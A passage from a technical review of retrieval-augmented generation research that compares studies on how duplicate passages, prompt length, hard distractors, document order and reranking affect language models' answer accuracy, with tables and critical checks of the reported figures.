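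Reading the documents separately may reduce the advantage of repeated claims. Wang and colleagues gave each document to a separate copy of the model, let the copies debate for up to three rounds, and combined their answers in a separate step. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 27.3% to 43.1% on FaithEval, but only from 32.6% to 34.4% on their own test. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) extended the method to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. The extended method beat a single prompt on documents written from templates, but simple rules could solve those cases perfectly. It did worse than a single prompt on more natural text.

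### Removing copies before the model reads them

Duplicates often come from the search system itself. Many systems combine keyword search with search by meaning, and both can return the same passage, as *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. Splitting documents into overlapping chunks also creates repeats, according to *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026). An agent that runs several similar searches can collect the same page more than once.

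Ross and colleagues found that adding exact copies of the gold passage did not significantly help small models, which suggests that removing such copies would shorten the prompt with little loss of accuracy. Removing repeats of a wrong passage should help more, because the repeats make its claims look better supported. Naphade recommends deduplication for this reason but did not measure its effect on answers. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites a supplier's claim that removing redundancy improved accuracy by up to 78 times, which is only possible if accuracy started below 1.3%.

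Deduplication does not determine which version is right. A filter for exact copies would keep all four ferry pages, because each has a different year and figure. A filter for similar text might keep only the top-ranked page, which gives the 2024 figure. To answer the question about current staff, the system would have to recognise the four pages as versions of one another and keep the newest, but the question about 2023 would require keeping an old one.

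None of these experiments isolates the effect of duplicates in live web search. Naphade's passages came from Google but were presented in prepared prompts, and the other controlled tests used artificial lists, fictional events or altered documents.

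## Effects of distractor share, document count and length, separated

Researchers have tried to vary the length of a prompt, the number of documents in it and the share of hard distractors one at a time. Length alone lowers accuracy on reasoning tasks, even when the added text is blank, although the largest models tested lose much less accuracy. The number of documents seems to matter mainly because of what the documents contain. When most of a long prompt is harmless text, the first hard distractors cause much of the drop in accuracy, but real search results are rarely mostly harmless text.

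### The same question in a longer prompt

*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) kept the question and the facts the same and changed only the text around them. Each of the 300 true-or-false questions required two facts, such as which room a person is in and what kind of floor that room has. The researchers put each fact in a short paragraph, then added irrelevant text to lengthen the prompt from about 250 tokens to 3,000. Average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing, even though 3,000 tokens was far below their maximum input length.

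In another version, the prompt contained only copies of the two relevant paragraphs. Accuracy still fell with length for every model, though for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than it did with irrelevant text. The prompt had no distractors, and the facts appeared throughout it, so neither distraction nor position can easily explain this loss.

Irrelevant text from books usually did more harm than paragraphs from other questions of the same type. This reverses the usual finding that text on the same topic does more harm. But the researchers had excluded any paragraph that mentioned the people or places in the question, so the similar paragraphs could not suggest a wrong answer.

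Longer prompts also led some models to ignore instructions. These models more often replied that the text lacked the information, and when asked to reason first, they more often gave the answer before the reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved most models' accuracy, but only GPT-4 benefited more from it as prompts grew.

### Blank and masked text

A model could do worse on a long prompt because it fails to find the relevant text or fails to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the two separately. They put the evidence first, the question last and irrelevant essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word. With prompts extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as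 in short prompts, but its accuracy on the problems was 24.2% lower.

The researchers then replaced the essays with spaces, which should distract a model very little. With 30,000 spaces, Llama lost 48 points on a task that involved adding three numbers from a list, and Mistral-7B lost 30 points on school mathematics.

Finally, they masked the extra tokens so that the model could not attend to them at all. Accuracy changed as follows with 30,000 masked tokens between the evidence and the question:

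| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Masked tokens receive no attention weight, so they cannot take any from the evidence. They still increase the distance between the evidence and the question, which affects attention through the position encoding. This experiment is therefore better evidence that distance does harm than that length itself does.

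Du and colleagues also kept the distance constant by putting the spaces before the evidence, so the evidence came right before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. But the models could attend to the spaces in this test, so the spaces could take attention weight from the evidence. Neither test removes both distance and competing tokens, so the harm from "length alone" may come from both.

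Masking also produces an input unlike anything in the models' training data, which may be why Llama lost 50 points on the coding task with masked tokens but only about 19 with spaces.

Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task, 7 points on school mathematics and 1 to 3 points on the other two tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics and lost 2 to 4 on multiple-choice questions and code. The results for Claude are hard to interpret because they include a loss of 67.6 points on multiple-choice questions, and the figures for two of the other tasks are identical, which suggests a copying error.

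More recent models still lose some accuracy on harder problems. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking, and reports accuracy drops of 9% to 15% on difficult mathematics when the problem came with a long input or as a subtask. The models also wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens for the same problems. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, distractors that closely resembled the question made models reason for longer. Long inputs and confusing passages may therefore reduce accuracy in different ways, though neither study shows that the change in reasoning length causes the errors.

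As a simple remedy, Du and colleagues propose having the model copy out the relevant text and then answer from a new prompt that contains only that text and the question. On school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% with no added text, so shortening the prompt does not explain the whole gain. GPT-4o improved by at most 4 points on two sets of questions about documents. The method depends on the model finding the right text, which is harder when several documents look relevant.

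### More documents in the same number of tokens

To isolate the effect of the number of documents, *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue. Each question comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which are needed for the answer. The researchers removed distractors in stages until only the needed paragraphs remained. At each stage, they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with nearby text from the same Wikipedia pages, which kept the total length the same and the needed paragraphs in similar positions.

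Most models did better with fewer documents. Scores rose by an average of 5% to 10% for Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, though less for their smaller versions, while Qwen2's scores barely changed. The final version of the paper reports losses of up to 20% from additional documents.

Reducing the number of documents also changed the irrelevant text. The original distractors were included because they resembled the question, while the replacement text came from the same pages as the remaining paragraphs. The original distractors may have been more misleading, so removing them, rather than having fewer documents, could explain the improvement.

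A second experiment supports this explanation. When the distractors were random Wikipedia paragraphs, the larger models improved as the number of documents rose. If the number of documents were harmful in itself, random documents should have done some harm too. Levy, Mazor and colleagues conclude that handling many documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long context, but their results fit equally well with the view that the documents' content matters and their number has little effect of its own.

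### Distractors at different lengths

Distractors seem to do more harm in longer prompts. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Context rot is the loss of accuracy, from any cause, as the input grows.

In the main test with distractors, the researchers asked for the best writing advice the writer had received from a college classmate. One sentence in a long text gave the answer, which was to write every week. The researchers wrote four distractors, including advice from a professor and from a high school classmate. They compared prompts with zero, one or all four distractors at up to eight input lengths.

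One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. This effect grew with input length, and some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. Claude models were the least likely to give a wrong answer because they often said they could not find the answer, while GPT models were the most likely to answer confidently and incorrectly.

The distractor test used only one target sentence for each of two subjects, so its results may depend heavily on the wording of a few sentences. Chroma presents most of the results in charts without exact figures, which makes it hard to compare the effect sizes with those in other studies.

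Chroma sells retrieval software, which is more valuable if models handle long prompts badly. Hong wrote the report with Troynikov and Huber, who are both cofounders of the company. The team released its code, so others can check the results.

Even without distractors, accuracy fell as length increased, and it fell faster when the target sentence was worded less like the question. Moving that sentence among 11 positions made no notable difference. This agrees with other simple search tests on recent models.

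All 18 models did better on average when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the irrelevant essays than when it left the essays coherent. The researchers had expected the target sentence to stand out more in coherent text, and they do not know why the opposite happened.

In a more realistic test, the models answered 306 questions about past conversations. They received either the full history, which averaged 113,000 tokens, or just the relevant parts, which averaged about 300. Every model was more accurate with the short version, and letting models reason first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The test does not separate the effects of length, distractors and position.

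### The first tenth of the hard distractors

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the prompt length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors. To get these distractors, they used BM25, a keyword search method, to find Wikipedia passages related to each question, and had another model remove any that contained the answer. They filled the rest of each prompt with either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler sentence. Every prompt included the gold passage, and the passages were in random order.

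At 128,000 tokens, each prompt held roughly 1,000 passages. Three models had the following accuracy on Natural Questions:

| Model and filler | No hard distractors | 1% hard | 10% hard | 40% hard | All hard | Share of loss in first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, repeated sentence | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random passages | 82.5% | 76.5% | 66.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 83% |
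| Qwen2.5-7B, repeated sentence | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 41.0% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random passages | 44.5% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, repeated sentence | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 77.5% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, random passages | 91.5% | 87.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 76.5% | 63% |

The last column shows the accuracy lost between 0% and 10% hard distractors as a share of the total loss between 0% and 100%. If every hard distractor did equal harm, that share would be 10%. Gao and colleagues give 58% for Qwen2.5-7B with the repeated sentence, but their detailed results give 63%, and 58% matches the figure for Llama-3.1-8B. Each score comes from only 200 questions, so chance can move it by about six points either way. This makes the exact shares unreliable, but the steep early drop appears in most of the tests.

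A small percentage of hard distractors can greatly reduce accuracy in a long prompt partly because it amounts to many passages. The first tenth to be replaced is about 100 passages. Replacing the first 1%, or about ten passages, lowered Llama's accuracy by only 1.5 points when the filler was the repeated sentence and by 6 points when it was random passages. In a prompt of 4,000 tokens, a tenth is only about three passages, and replacing that much of the repeated sentence with hard distractors did not lower Llama's accuracy.

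The pattern also fails to hold on some questions that require several facts. On HotpotQA with random passages as filler, Qwen3-Next scored 69.0% with no hard distractors and 69.5% with only hard ones, so random passages lowered its score as much as related ones did.

The same experiments show how the harm from length depends on the kind of text. Here is how accuracy on Natural Questions changed between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens:

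| Model | Repeated sentence | Random passages | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% → 87.0% | 88.5% → 82.5% | 82.5% → 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% → 68.0% | 78.5% → 44.5% | 74.0% → 32.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0% → 91.5% | 94.0% → 91.5% | 88.0% → 77.5% |

Lengthening the context with harmless filler lowered Llama's accuracy by only 2 points here, far less than in Du and colleagues' tests. The task may explain the difference, since Natural Questions mostly requires finding one fact. On HotpotQA, the same filler reduced Llama's accuracy from 86.5% to 70.0%.

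The last column overstates the effect of length because the longer prompts also contain about 30 times as many hard distractors. A fairer comparison keeps the number of hard distractors near 100, which is 80% of the distractors in a 16,000-token prompt but 10% in a 128,000-token one. With the repeated sentence filling the rest, accuracy fell from the shorter prompt to the longer one, from 78.0% to 72.5% for Llama, from 86.5% to 84.5% for Qwen3-Next and from 62.0% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Only the drop for Qwen2.5-7B is clearly larger than chance would explain. For the other two models, most of the loss in long prompts seems to come from having more hard distractors.

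### Why the first hard distractors take the most attention

The softmax formula explains why the curve is steep at first. Suppose that the gold passage and *N* distractors all have the same number of tokens, and that a share *p* of the distractors are hard. Their tokens score Δ<sub>h</sub> below the gold passage's tokens, while those of the weaker distractors score Δ<sub>e</sub> below them. Ignoring the question and instructions, the gold passage's share of the attention is

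$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)A + pB}, \qquad A = N e^{-\Delta_e}, \quad B = N e^{-\Delta_h}$$

In the denominator, 1 represents the gold passage, (1 − *p*)*A* the weaker distractors and *pB* the hard ones. Suppose there are 100 distractors and the scores are 9 for gold tokens, 8 for hard ones and 1 for weaker ones. Then *A* = 100*e*<sup>−8</sup> ≈ 0.03 and *B* = 100*e*<sup>−1</sup> ≈ 36.8, which gives the following results:

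| Hard distractors among 100 | Attention on the gold passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

The first ten hard distractors cause 80% of the gold passage's total loss of attention, and with 50 it has little attention left. Partial filtering may not help much, because replacing half of 100 hard distractors with weak ones raises the gold passage's share in the table only from 0.03 to 0.05.

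Gao and colleagues' formula omits the number of tokens in the gold passage, which makes *A* and *B* too large by that factor. This lowers the whole curve but doesn't change the ratio *B*/*A* = *e*<sup>Δe − Δh</sup>. A token from a hard distractor adds *B*/*A* times as much to the denominator as a token from a weaker one.

To check the assumption about scores, the researchers measured the 1% to 2% of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that respond most strongly to the gold passage. Gold tokens scored about 7 to 10 higher than tokens of the repeated sentence but only 2 to 3 higher than hard distractor tokens. On average, hard distractor tokens scored 5.83 higher than tokens of the repeated sentence, so each added about 340 times as much to the denominator.

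The formula does not predict the accuracy curve very closely. With 1,000 distractors and margins of 9 and 3, close to those measured, it predicts that the gold passage's attention would fall by 31% of its total drop when 1% of the distractors were hard, and by 83% when 10% were. Llama's accuracy had fallen by 6% and 58% of its total drop at those points. Evidently, the model can often answer correctly even when the gold passage gets a much smaller share of these heads' attention. The formula also uses average scores, although a passage's highest-scoring tokens contribute most to its attention.

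Gao and colleagues tried to increase attention on the gold passage by dividing the scores by 0.9 before softmax, which widens the differences between them. This lowered accuracy at every share of hard distractors. They suggest that the change disrupted calculations the model had learned with ordinary scores. It therefore remains unclear how much of the loss of accuracy is caused by the loss of attention.

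### Removing hard or random passages

Filtering a prompt removes distractors and shortens it at the same time. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues compared two ways of cutting prompts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One set of prompts began with 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages, and the researchers removed only hard ones. The other began with the opposite mixture, and they removed only random ones:

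| Prompt length | Hard share when removing hard distractors | Hard share when removing random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 tokens | 80% | 20% |
| 89,000 tokens | 71% | 29% |
| 47,000 tokens | 44% | 56% |
| 27,000 tokens | 3% | 97% |

Down to 47,000 tokens, both methods improved accuracy by nearly the same amount. Below that length, removing hard distractors worked better. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of ordinary filtering comes from shortening the prompt, and that the choice of passages matters only when almost no hard distractors remain.

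This experiment is less independent of the main result than it may seem. Accuracy changes little between 20% and 80% hard distractors, so both sets of prompts started with similar accuracy. At 47,000 tokens, they also had almost the same mixture of passages. Similar gains were therefore likely, even though the researchers had removed different passages.

In another test, the researchers shortened the prompts while keeping the hard share at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose along similar curves in all three. They attribute the gain to length alone, but the number of hard distractors also fell by about four fifths. The earlier comparison with 100 hard passages suggests this reduction could explain much of the gain.

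The results support removing passages of either kind from a long prompt when the gold passage is certain to remain. They are less useful for deciding how to choose passages when a filter might remove the gold one.

### Whether precision matters more than recall

Gao and colleagues advise prioritising precision over recall to keep hard distractors out of the prompt. But their prompts always contain the gold passage, so the experiments measure only the harm from low precision, and not what happens when a stricter search misses the answer.

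The loss from a missing passage can be much larger. In Levy, Mazor and colleagues' experiment, models scored between 0.19 and 0.61 when they received only the supporting documents, on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the reference answer. Without any documents, they scored between 0.01 and 0.05. A missing passage matters less when the model can answer without it, but these models could answer almost none of the questions from memory.

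The trade-off depends on the recall gained and the accuracy lost. If *R* is the probability that the gold passage is in the prompt, *a* is accuracy when it is there and *c* is accuracy when it is missing, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = R\,a + (1-R)\,c$$

As an illustration, suppose a system increases the number of passages from about 100 to 1,000, all of them hard distractors except the gold one. Chen and colleagues found that this increase raised the recall of their best retriever from 47.7% to 76.7% on difficult questions. Treat those figures as the probability of finding a single gold passage, and suppose that the model can never answer without it. Using Gao and colleagues' results for hard distractors at 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, the overall accuracies would be:

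| Model | Accuracy with the gold passage, 16,000 → 128,000 tokens | Overall accuracy, 100 → 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% → 62.0% | 36% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% → 32.5% | 30% → 25% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 84.0% → 77.5% | 40% → 59% |

The extra recall is worth having for two of the three models, by a wide margin for the largest. The exact figures mean little because the calculation combines different questions and documents. But it shows that a steep loss from the first hard distractors does not by itself make precision more important than recall. If a retriever already finds the gold passage in its first few results, extra passages add little recall and precision matters more.

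Search results also differ from the mixtures in this experiment because the highest-ranked passages are mostly on the topic of the question. The share of hard distractors is therefore already high in a prompt with only ten passages. Reducing the share from 10% to 1% would take an almost perfect filter, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such a low share is difficult to achieve in practice. They also did not measure the distracting effect of each passage, so removing a few that suggest a wrong answer might help more than their averages imply.

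Gao and colleagues also claim that keeping hard distractors out of the search results matters more than filtering them afterwards. In a single prompt, it makes no difference whether the search never returned a passage or a filter removed it before the model read it. The distinction could matter for an agent, which may act on a bad page before anything removes it, but an agent can also search again after missing a good page.

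The case for favouring precision is weakest for large models. When hard distractors replaced the repeated sentence at 128,000 tokens, Natural Questions accuracy fell by 35.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 14 points for Qwen3-Next-80B. Gao and colleagues tested no model larger than Qwen3-Next-80B.

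## Position and distractors together in real search results

The experiments that find large position effects usually move one gold passage among irrelevant ones. A real search may return several relevant passages or none, and it also tends to rank hard distractors near the top. The order of five or ten passages from such a search has little effect on average accuracy, though order seems to matter more with dozens. The number of passages worth including depends on the retriever and the model, and some recent models were still improving at 200 passages.

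### One hard distractor among weak ones

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu and colleagues began with a controlled test on 500 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Each prompt held five passages. The researchers called an irrelevant passage hard if its distracting effect (the probability that a model answers from it instead of abstaining) was above 0.8, and weak if it was below 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B had these accuracies:

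| Hard distractor | Gold passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| In 3rd place | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| In 5th place | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

Moving the gold passage among weak distractors changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Replacing a weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by an average of 6.1 points in third place and 7.4 points in fifth, so having a hard distractor mattered more than where it or the gold passage appeared.

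The position of the hard distractor also mattered. When the prompt contained one hard distractor, four weak ones and no gold passage, Qwen answered instead of abstaining 36–44% of the time if the hard distractor was near the beginning or end, and 28–34% if it was in the middle. Hard distractors therefore misled Qwen most in roughly the same positions where it used a gold passage best. The other three models in the study, Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, were less sensitive than Qwen to the position of the gold passage.

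### Better searches return more hard distractors

The researchers then used real search results from 27.5 million short Wikipedia passages. They compared the keyword search BM25 with BGE, which searches by meaning, and ran each with and without a reranker that re-sorted the top 25 results. The first two columns below give the share of questions with at least one hard distractor for Qwen, and the last gives Qwen's accuracy with the top five passages in random order:

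| Search system | Hard distractor in top 5 | Hard distractor in top 10 | Accuracy with top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.1% | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| BM25 and reranker | 49.3% | 59.6% | 59.8% |
| BGE | 49.8% | 62.8% | 68.4% |
| BGE and reranker | 52.7% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The paper's headline claim that over 60% of questions have a hard distractor in the top ten holds only for the two BGE systems. The share also varies by question set. With BGE and the reranker, it is 45% for TriviaQA and 76% for each of the other two sets.

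Cuconasu and colleagues conclude that retrieved passages lower accuracy on more than 60% of their test questions. But the table counts passages that would mislead Qwen if it read them alone, and some of these may have no effect when the context also includes a passage containing the answer. The retrieval systems that returned the most hard distractors also led to the most correct answers, because they found relevant passages more often.

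### Five ways to order the same passages

The researchers arranged each set of search results in five ways:

- **Search order:** the highest-ranked passage comes first.
- **Reversed:** the highest-ranked passage comes last, next to the question.
- **Random:** a shuffle, which served as the baseline.
- **Most useful places:** the highest-ranked passage goes where the model had made best use of a gold passage, the next goes in the second-best place, and so on. For Qwen, the places in order of preference were 5, 1, 4, 3 and 2.
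- **Least distracting places:** the highest-ranked passage goes where a hard distractor had misled the model least. For Qwen, the order was 3, 2, 4, 1 and 5.

With the top five passages from BGE and the reranker, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Search order | Reversed | Random | Most useful places | Least distracting places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
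| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

None of these scores differs significantly from the score for random order. The same was true with the other search systems and with ten passages, apart from one case in which using the most useful places scored 2.1 points higher than random order. Chance alone would make about three of the 56 such comparisons in the tables significant, so one exception means little.

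The tests compare each arrangement with a shuffle, though, not with search order. Search order scored lowest or tied for lowest for all four models with five passages and for three of the four with ten. A system that pastes results in search order might therefore gain a little from reversing them, but the study did not test this directly.

Llama-3.3-70B had little room to improve with any document order, since it averaged 72% on these question sets without any documents. This doesn't explain the result for Qwen, which averaged 44% without documents.

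### Why the two position effects cancel

Suppose a search for the year the Tarn Ness lighthouse was first lit returns the gold passage, a hard distractor about Skarra Point and three weak distractors. A rule compares the ranks of the gold passage and the hard distractor, then puts the higher one fifth, the position Qwen favours, and the other third. In the controlled test, Qwen's accuracy was 76.7% for the arrangement this produces when the gold passage ranks higher, and 71.6% for the one it produces when the hard distractor does.

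If the search ranks the gold passage above the distractor only half the time, the rule averages 74.2%, exactly what a coin toss would give. If *p* is the probability that the gold passage ranks higher, the gain over a coin toss is

$$\text{gain} = (p - 0.5) \times 5.1 \text{ points}$$

With *p* at 0.7, the gain is 1 point, which would be hard to detect with 1,500 questions, so the lack of a significant difference could mean either a small benefit or none. The benefit is even smaller in real prompts, because no order helps when every passage is irrelevant, and when several are relevant, one of them will often be in a good position anyway.

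Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, found further evidence that position matters little among five passages. They tried to predict whether six models would answer correctly from scores for how helpful or distracting each passage was. A predictor that learned a separate weight for each position did about as well as one that ignored position. On Natural Questions, the position-weighted predictions for Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.601 with the actual results, compared with 0.605 for the predictions that ignored position. However, half the prompts contained no relevant passage, and the difference between prompts with and without one probably accounts for most of the correlation and could hide a position effect of a few points.

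Order can still change the answer to a particular question. *Rank4Gen* (2026) tried every order of the relevant passages among a search's top five and found substantial differences in performance. *Stable-RAG* (2026) also reports that models reason inconsistently when the order changes. Average accuracy can hide these changes. If a new order corrects 8% of the answers and spoils another 8%, the score stays the same. A fixed ordering rule would not improve accuracy in that case, but a ranker trained on one model's preferences might.

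The experiment also used only short prompts. Ten passages of 256 tokens total about 2,600 tokens, while a 100,000-token context would hold about 390 such passages. The questions were about single facts, so the experiment does not show whether order matters when an answer depends on several documents.

### Reordering dozens of passages

Reordering did help in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, by Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), which used larger sets of search results. The researchers gave four models, including Gemma-2-9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, increasing numbers of Wikipedia passages, each under 100 words. They retrieved the passages with either BM25 or e5, a stronger retriever. The top 40 results included a relevant passage for 90% of the queries in Natural Questions with e5, compared with 73% with BM25.

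With the e5 retriever, accuracy first rose as the number of passages grew, then fell sharply or levelled off, while with BM25 it generally kept rising or fell only slightly. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy was below recall at every number of passages tested, so the model often failed to answer correctly even when a relevant passage was in the prompt.

To test whether the distractors caused this difference, Jin and colleagues put one gold passage among distractors from different retrievers, in random order. Distractors from e5 did more harm than random ones or those from BM25. For one question, about when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, the researchers labelled all five of e5's top distractors as related, but only two of BM25's. These labels are rough. One BM25 passage labelled unrelated describes south-west winds bringing heavy rain and a wet season that ends in September, and the reference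 answer was "Till September".

Their reordering puts the highest-ranked passages at the two ends of the context and the lowest-ranked in the middle. Six passages, numbered by rank, would appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2. The reordering made almost no difference with few passages but consistently raised accuracy with many, for both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and with both retrievers.

The two studies therefore agree where their passage counts overlap. Position effects tend to be larger in longer prompts, as Liu and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In a test with both images and text, *Who is in the Spotlight* found that accuracy in the middle kept falling as more items were retrieved, while accuracy at the ends changed little. If the accuracy gap between good and bad positions is 20 points instead of 5, reordering can be worthwhile even when the ranking often confuses gold passages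 with hard distractors.

The models and the baselines also differed. Forty passages nearly fill Gemma-2-9B's 8,192-token window, and some models use the beginning of a nearly full window poorly. Jin and colleagues compared their arrangement with search order, which puts the highest-ranked passage at the beginning, farthest from the question. Some of their gain may come from moving the passages ranked second and fourth next to the question, and a random shuffle might have produced part of that gain. Nobody has compared all these orders on the same models with both ten and forty passages, so these explanations remain untested.

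Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50,000 examples, each with 40 retrieved passages, and tested them on nine other question sets. The fine-tuned models were more accurate than the ordinary chat models, and their accuracy fell less as passages were added. Training on the full 40 passages worked best even for shorter prompts. Training on results from two retrievers worked better than using either alone, which suggests that part of what a model learns is how to handle the kinds of mistakes a particular retriever makes.

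### The best number of passages

After only a few documents, small models often lose more from extra distractors than they gain from added recall. In *Erase to Improve* (2025), a search agent based on Qwen2.5-3B scored 37.9% exact match on HotpotQA with one document, 41.5% with three and 38.9% with five. On MuSiQue, its score still rose slightly from three documents to five. In *APEX-Searcher* (2026), the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model also rose up to three documents and then levelled off or fell.

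The best number of documents to include is smaller when the retriever is stronger. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), accuracy peaked at one or two documents with the strongest retriever and about three with ColBERT, and was still rising at five with BM25. Similarly, in the Wikipedia experiment, going from five passages to ten in random order raised Qwen's accuracy by 4.9 points with BM25 but only 0.5 with BGE.

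Larger models can use far more. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, divided 609 news articles into chunks of 256 tokens and asked 50 questions that each required two to four facts from different articles. They increased the number of chunks from 4 to 200, or about 51,000 tokens:

| Chunks | Questions with all the evidence in the prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
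|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 58% | 24% | 38% |
| 10 | 28% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
| 25 | 44% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| 50 | 58% | 72% | 56% | 58% |
| 100 | 64% | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| 200 | 90% | 78% | 68% | 70% |

All three models scored highest with 200 chunks. With only 50 questions, chance can move each score by more than ten points, so the differences between neighbouring rows are unreliable. A larger test with 200 questions gave similar results. In that test, going from 10 chunks to 200 raised GLM-5.2's score from 53.0% to 72.5% and gpt-oss-120b's from 47.5% to 67.5%. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, rose only from 43.5% to 51.0%.

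These gains depend on the questions and the collection. Each question needs several facts, so recall of the complete set keeps rising long after a search has found one of them. The collection has only 6,296 chunks, and 200 results from the open web would probably contain all the evidence for fewer than 90% of such questions. Models can also do well without complete evidence. GPT-5 answered 58% of the questions correctly from four chunks.

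Longer prompts made it harder for the models to identify their evidence. Banerjee and colleagues also asked for the lines supporting each answer. As prompts grew from 4 to 200 chunks, the share of replies with both a correct answer and complete citations fell from 34% to 22% for GPT-5 and from 26% to 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of this fall may come from the scoring, which apparently did not penalise models for failing to cite evidence missing from the prompt. With four chunks, GPT-5 scored 34% even though only 14% of questions had all their evidence in the prompt. If so, replies to short prompts needed fewer citations to count as complete.

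The amount of text also affects how often a model abstains. In another test, five models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 read either 11 whole research papers or the three paragraphs from those papers that a search ranked highest. When the right paper contained the answer, the models abstained on 24–40% of questions with three paragraphs and 13–18% with whole papers. On 12 questions whose answers were not in the right paper, all five did better with three paragraphs, though 12 questions are too few to say by how much.

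### What reranking changes

Rerankers help mainly by changing which passages enter the prompt. In the Wikipedia experiment, reranking raised Qwen's accuracy with five shuffled passages by 8.8 points for BM25 and 2.6 points for BGE. Shuffling removed any benefit from the order, so the improvement came from choosing five better passages out of 25. Reranking also made extra passages less useful. Going from five to ten reranked BM25 passages added only 0.6 points.

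The position of the right passage can matter too, but a system can use this only if it can identify that passage. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested 254 questions about images for which the gold passage was in the top ten. Accuracy was 47.6% with the passage at its original rank, 50.8% when the researchers moved it to first place and 42.1% when they moved it to last. The gain from first place was too small to distinguish from chance, even though they moved the right passage every time, as an ideal reranker would. In the text experiment, by contrast, Qwen2.5-7B did better with the passage last than first, so an order that suits one model could hurt another.

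Ordinary rerankers are designed to move relevant passages up, and standard measures of their success treat all irrelevant passages alike. Trappolini and colleagues tested six models on sets of one relevant passage and four distractors. The models scored 5 to 9 points lower when the distractors were hard than when they were weak, although standard measures would rate the two kinds of set equally.

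They then simulated two ideal rerankers that chose five passages from 25. The first was given which passages were relevant and filled any remaining places by search rank. The second was also given how useful or distracting each passage was to the model, and filled the remaining places with the least distracting ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, switching from the first reranker to the second raised correct answers from 78.4% to 80.2% and cut wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%, while abstentions rose from 12.1% to 16.7%. Wrong answers fell by at least 40% for every model. Much of this benefit came from questions for which the search had found no relevant passage, where the model had to abstain to avoid a mistake.

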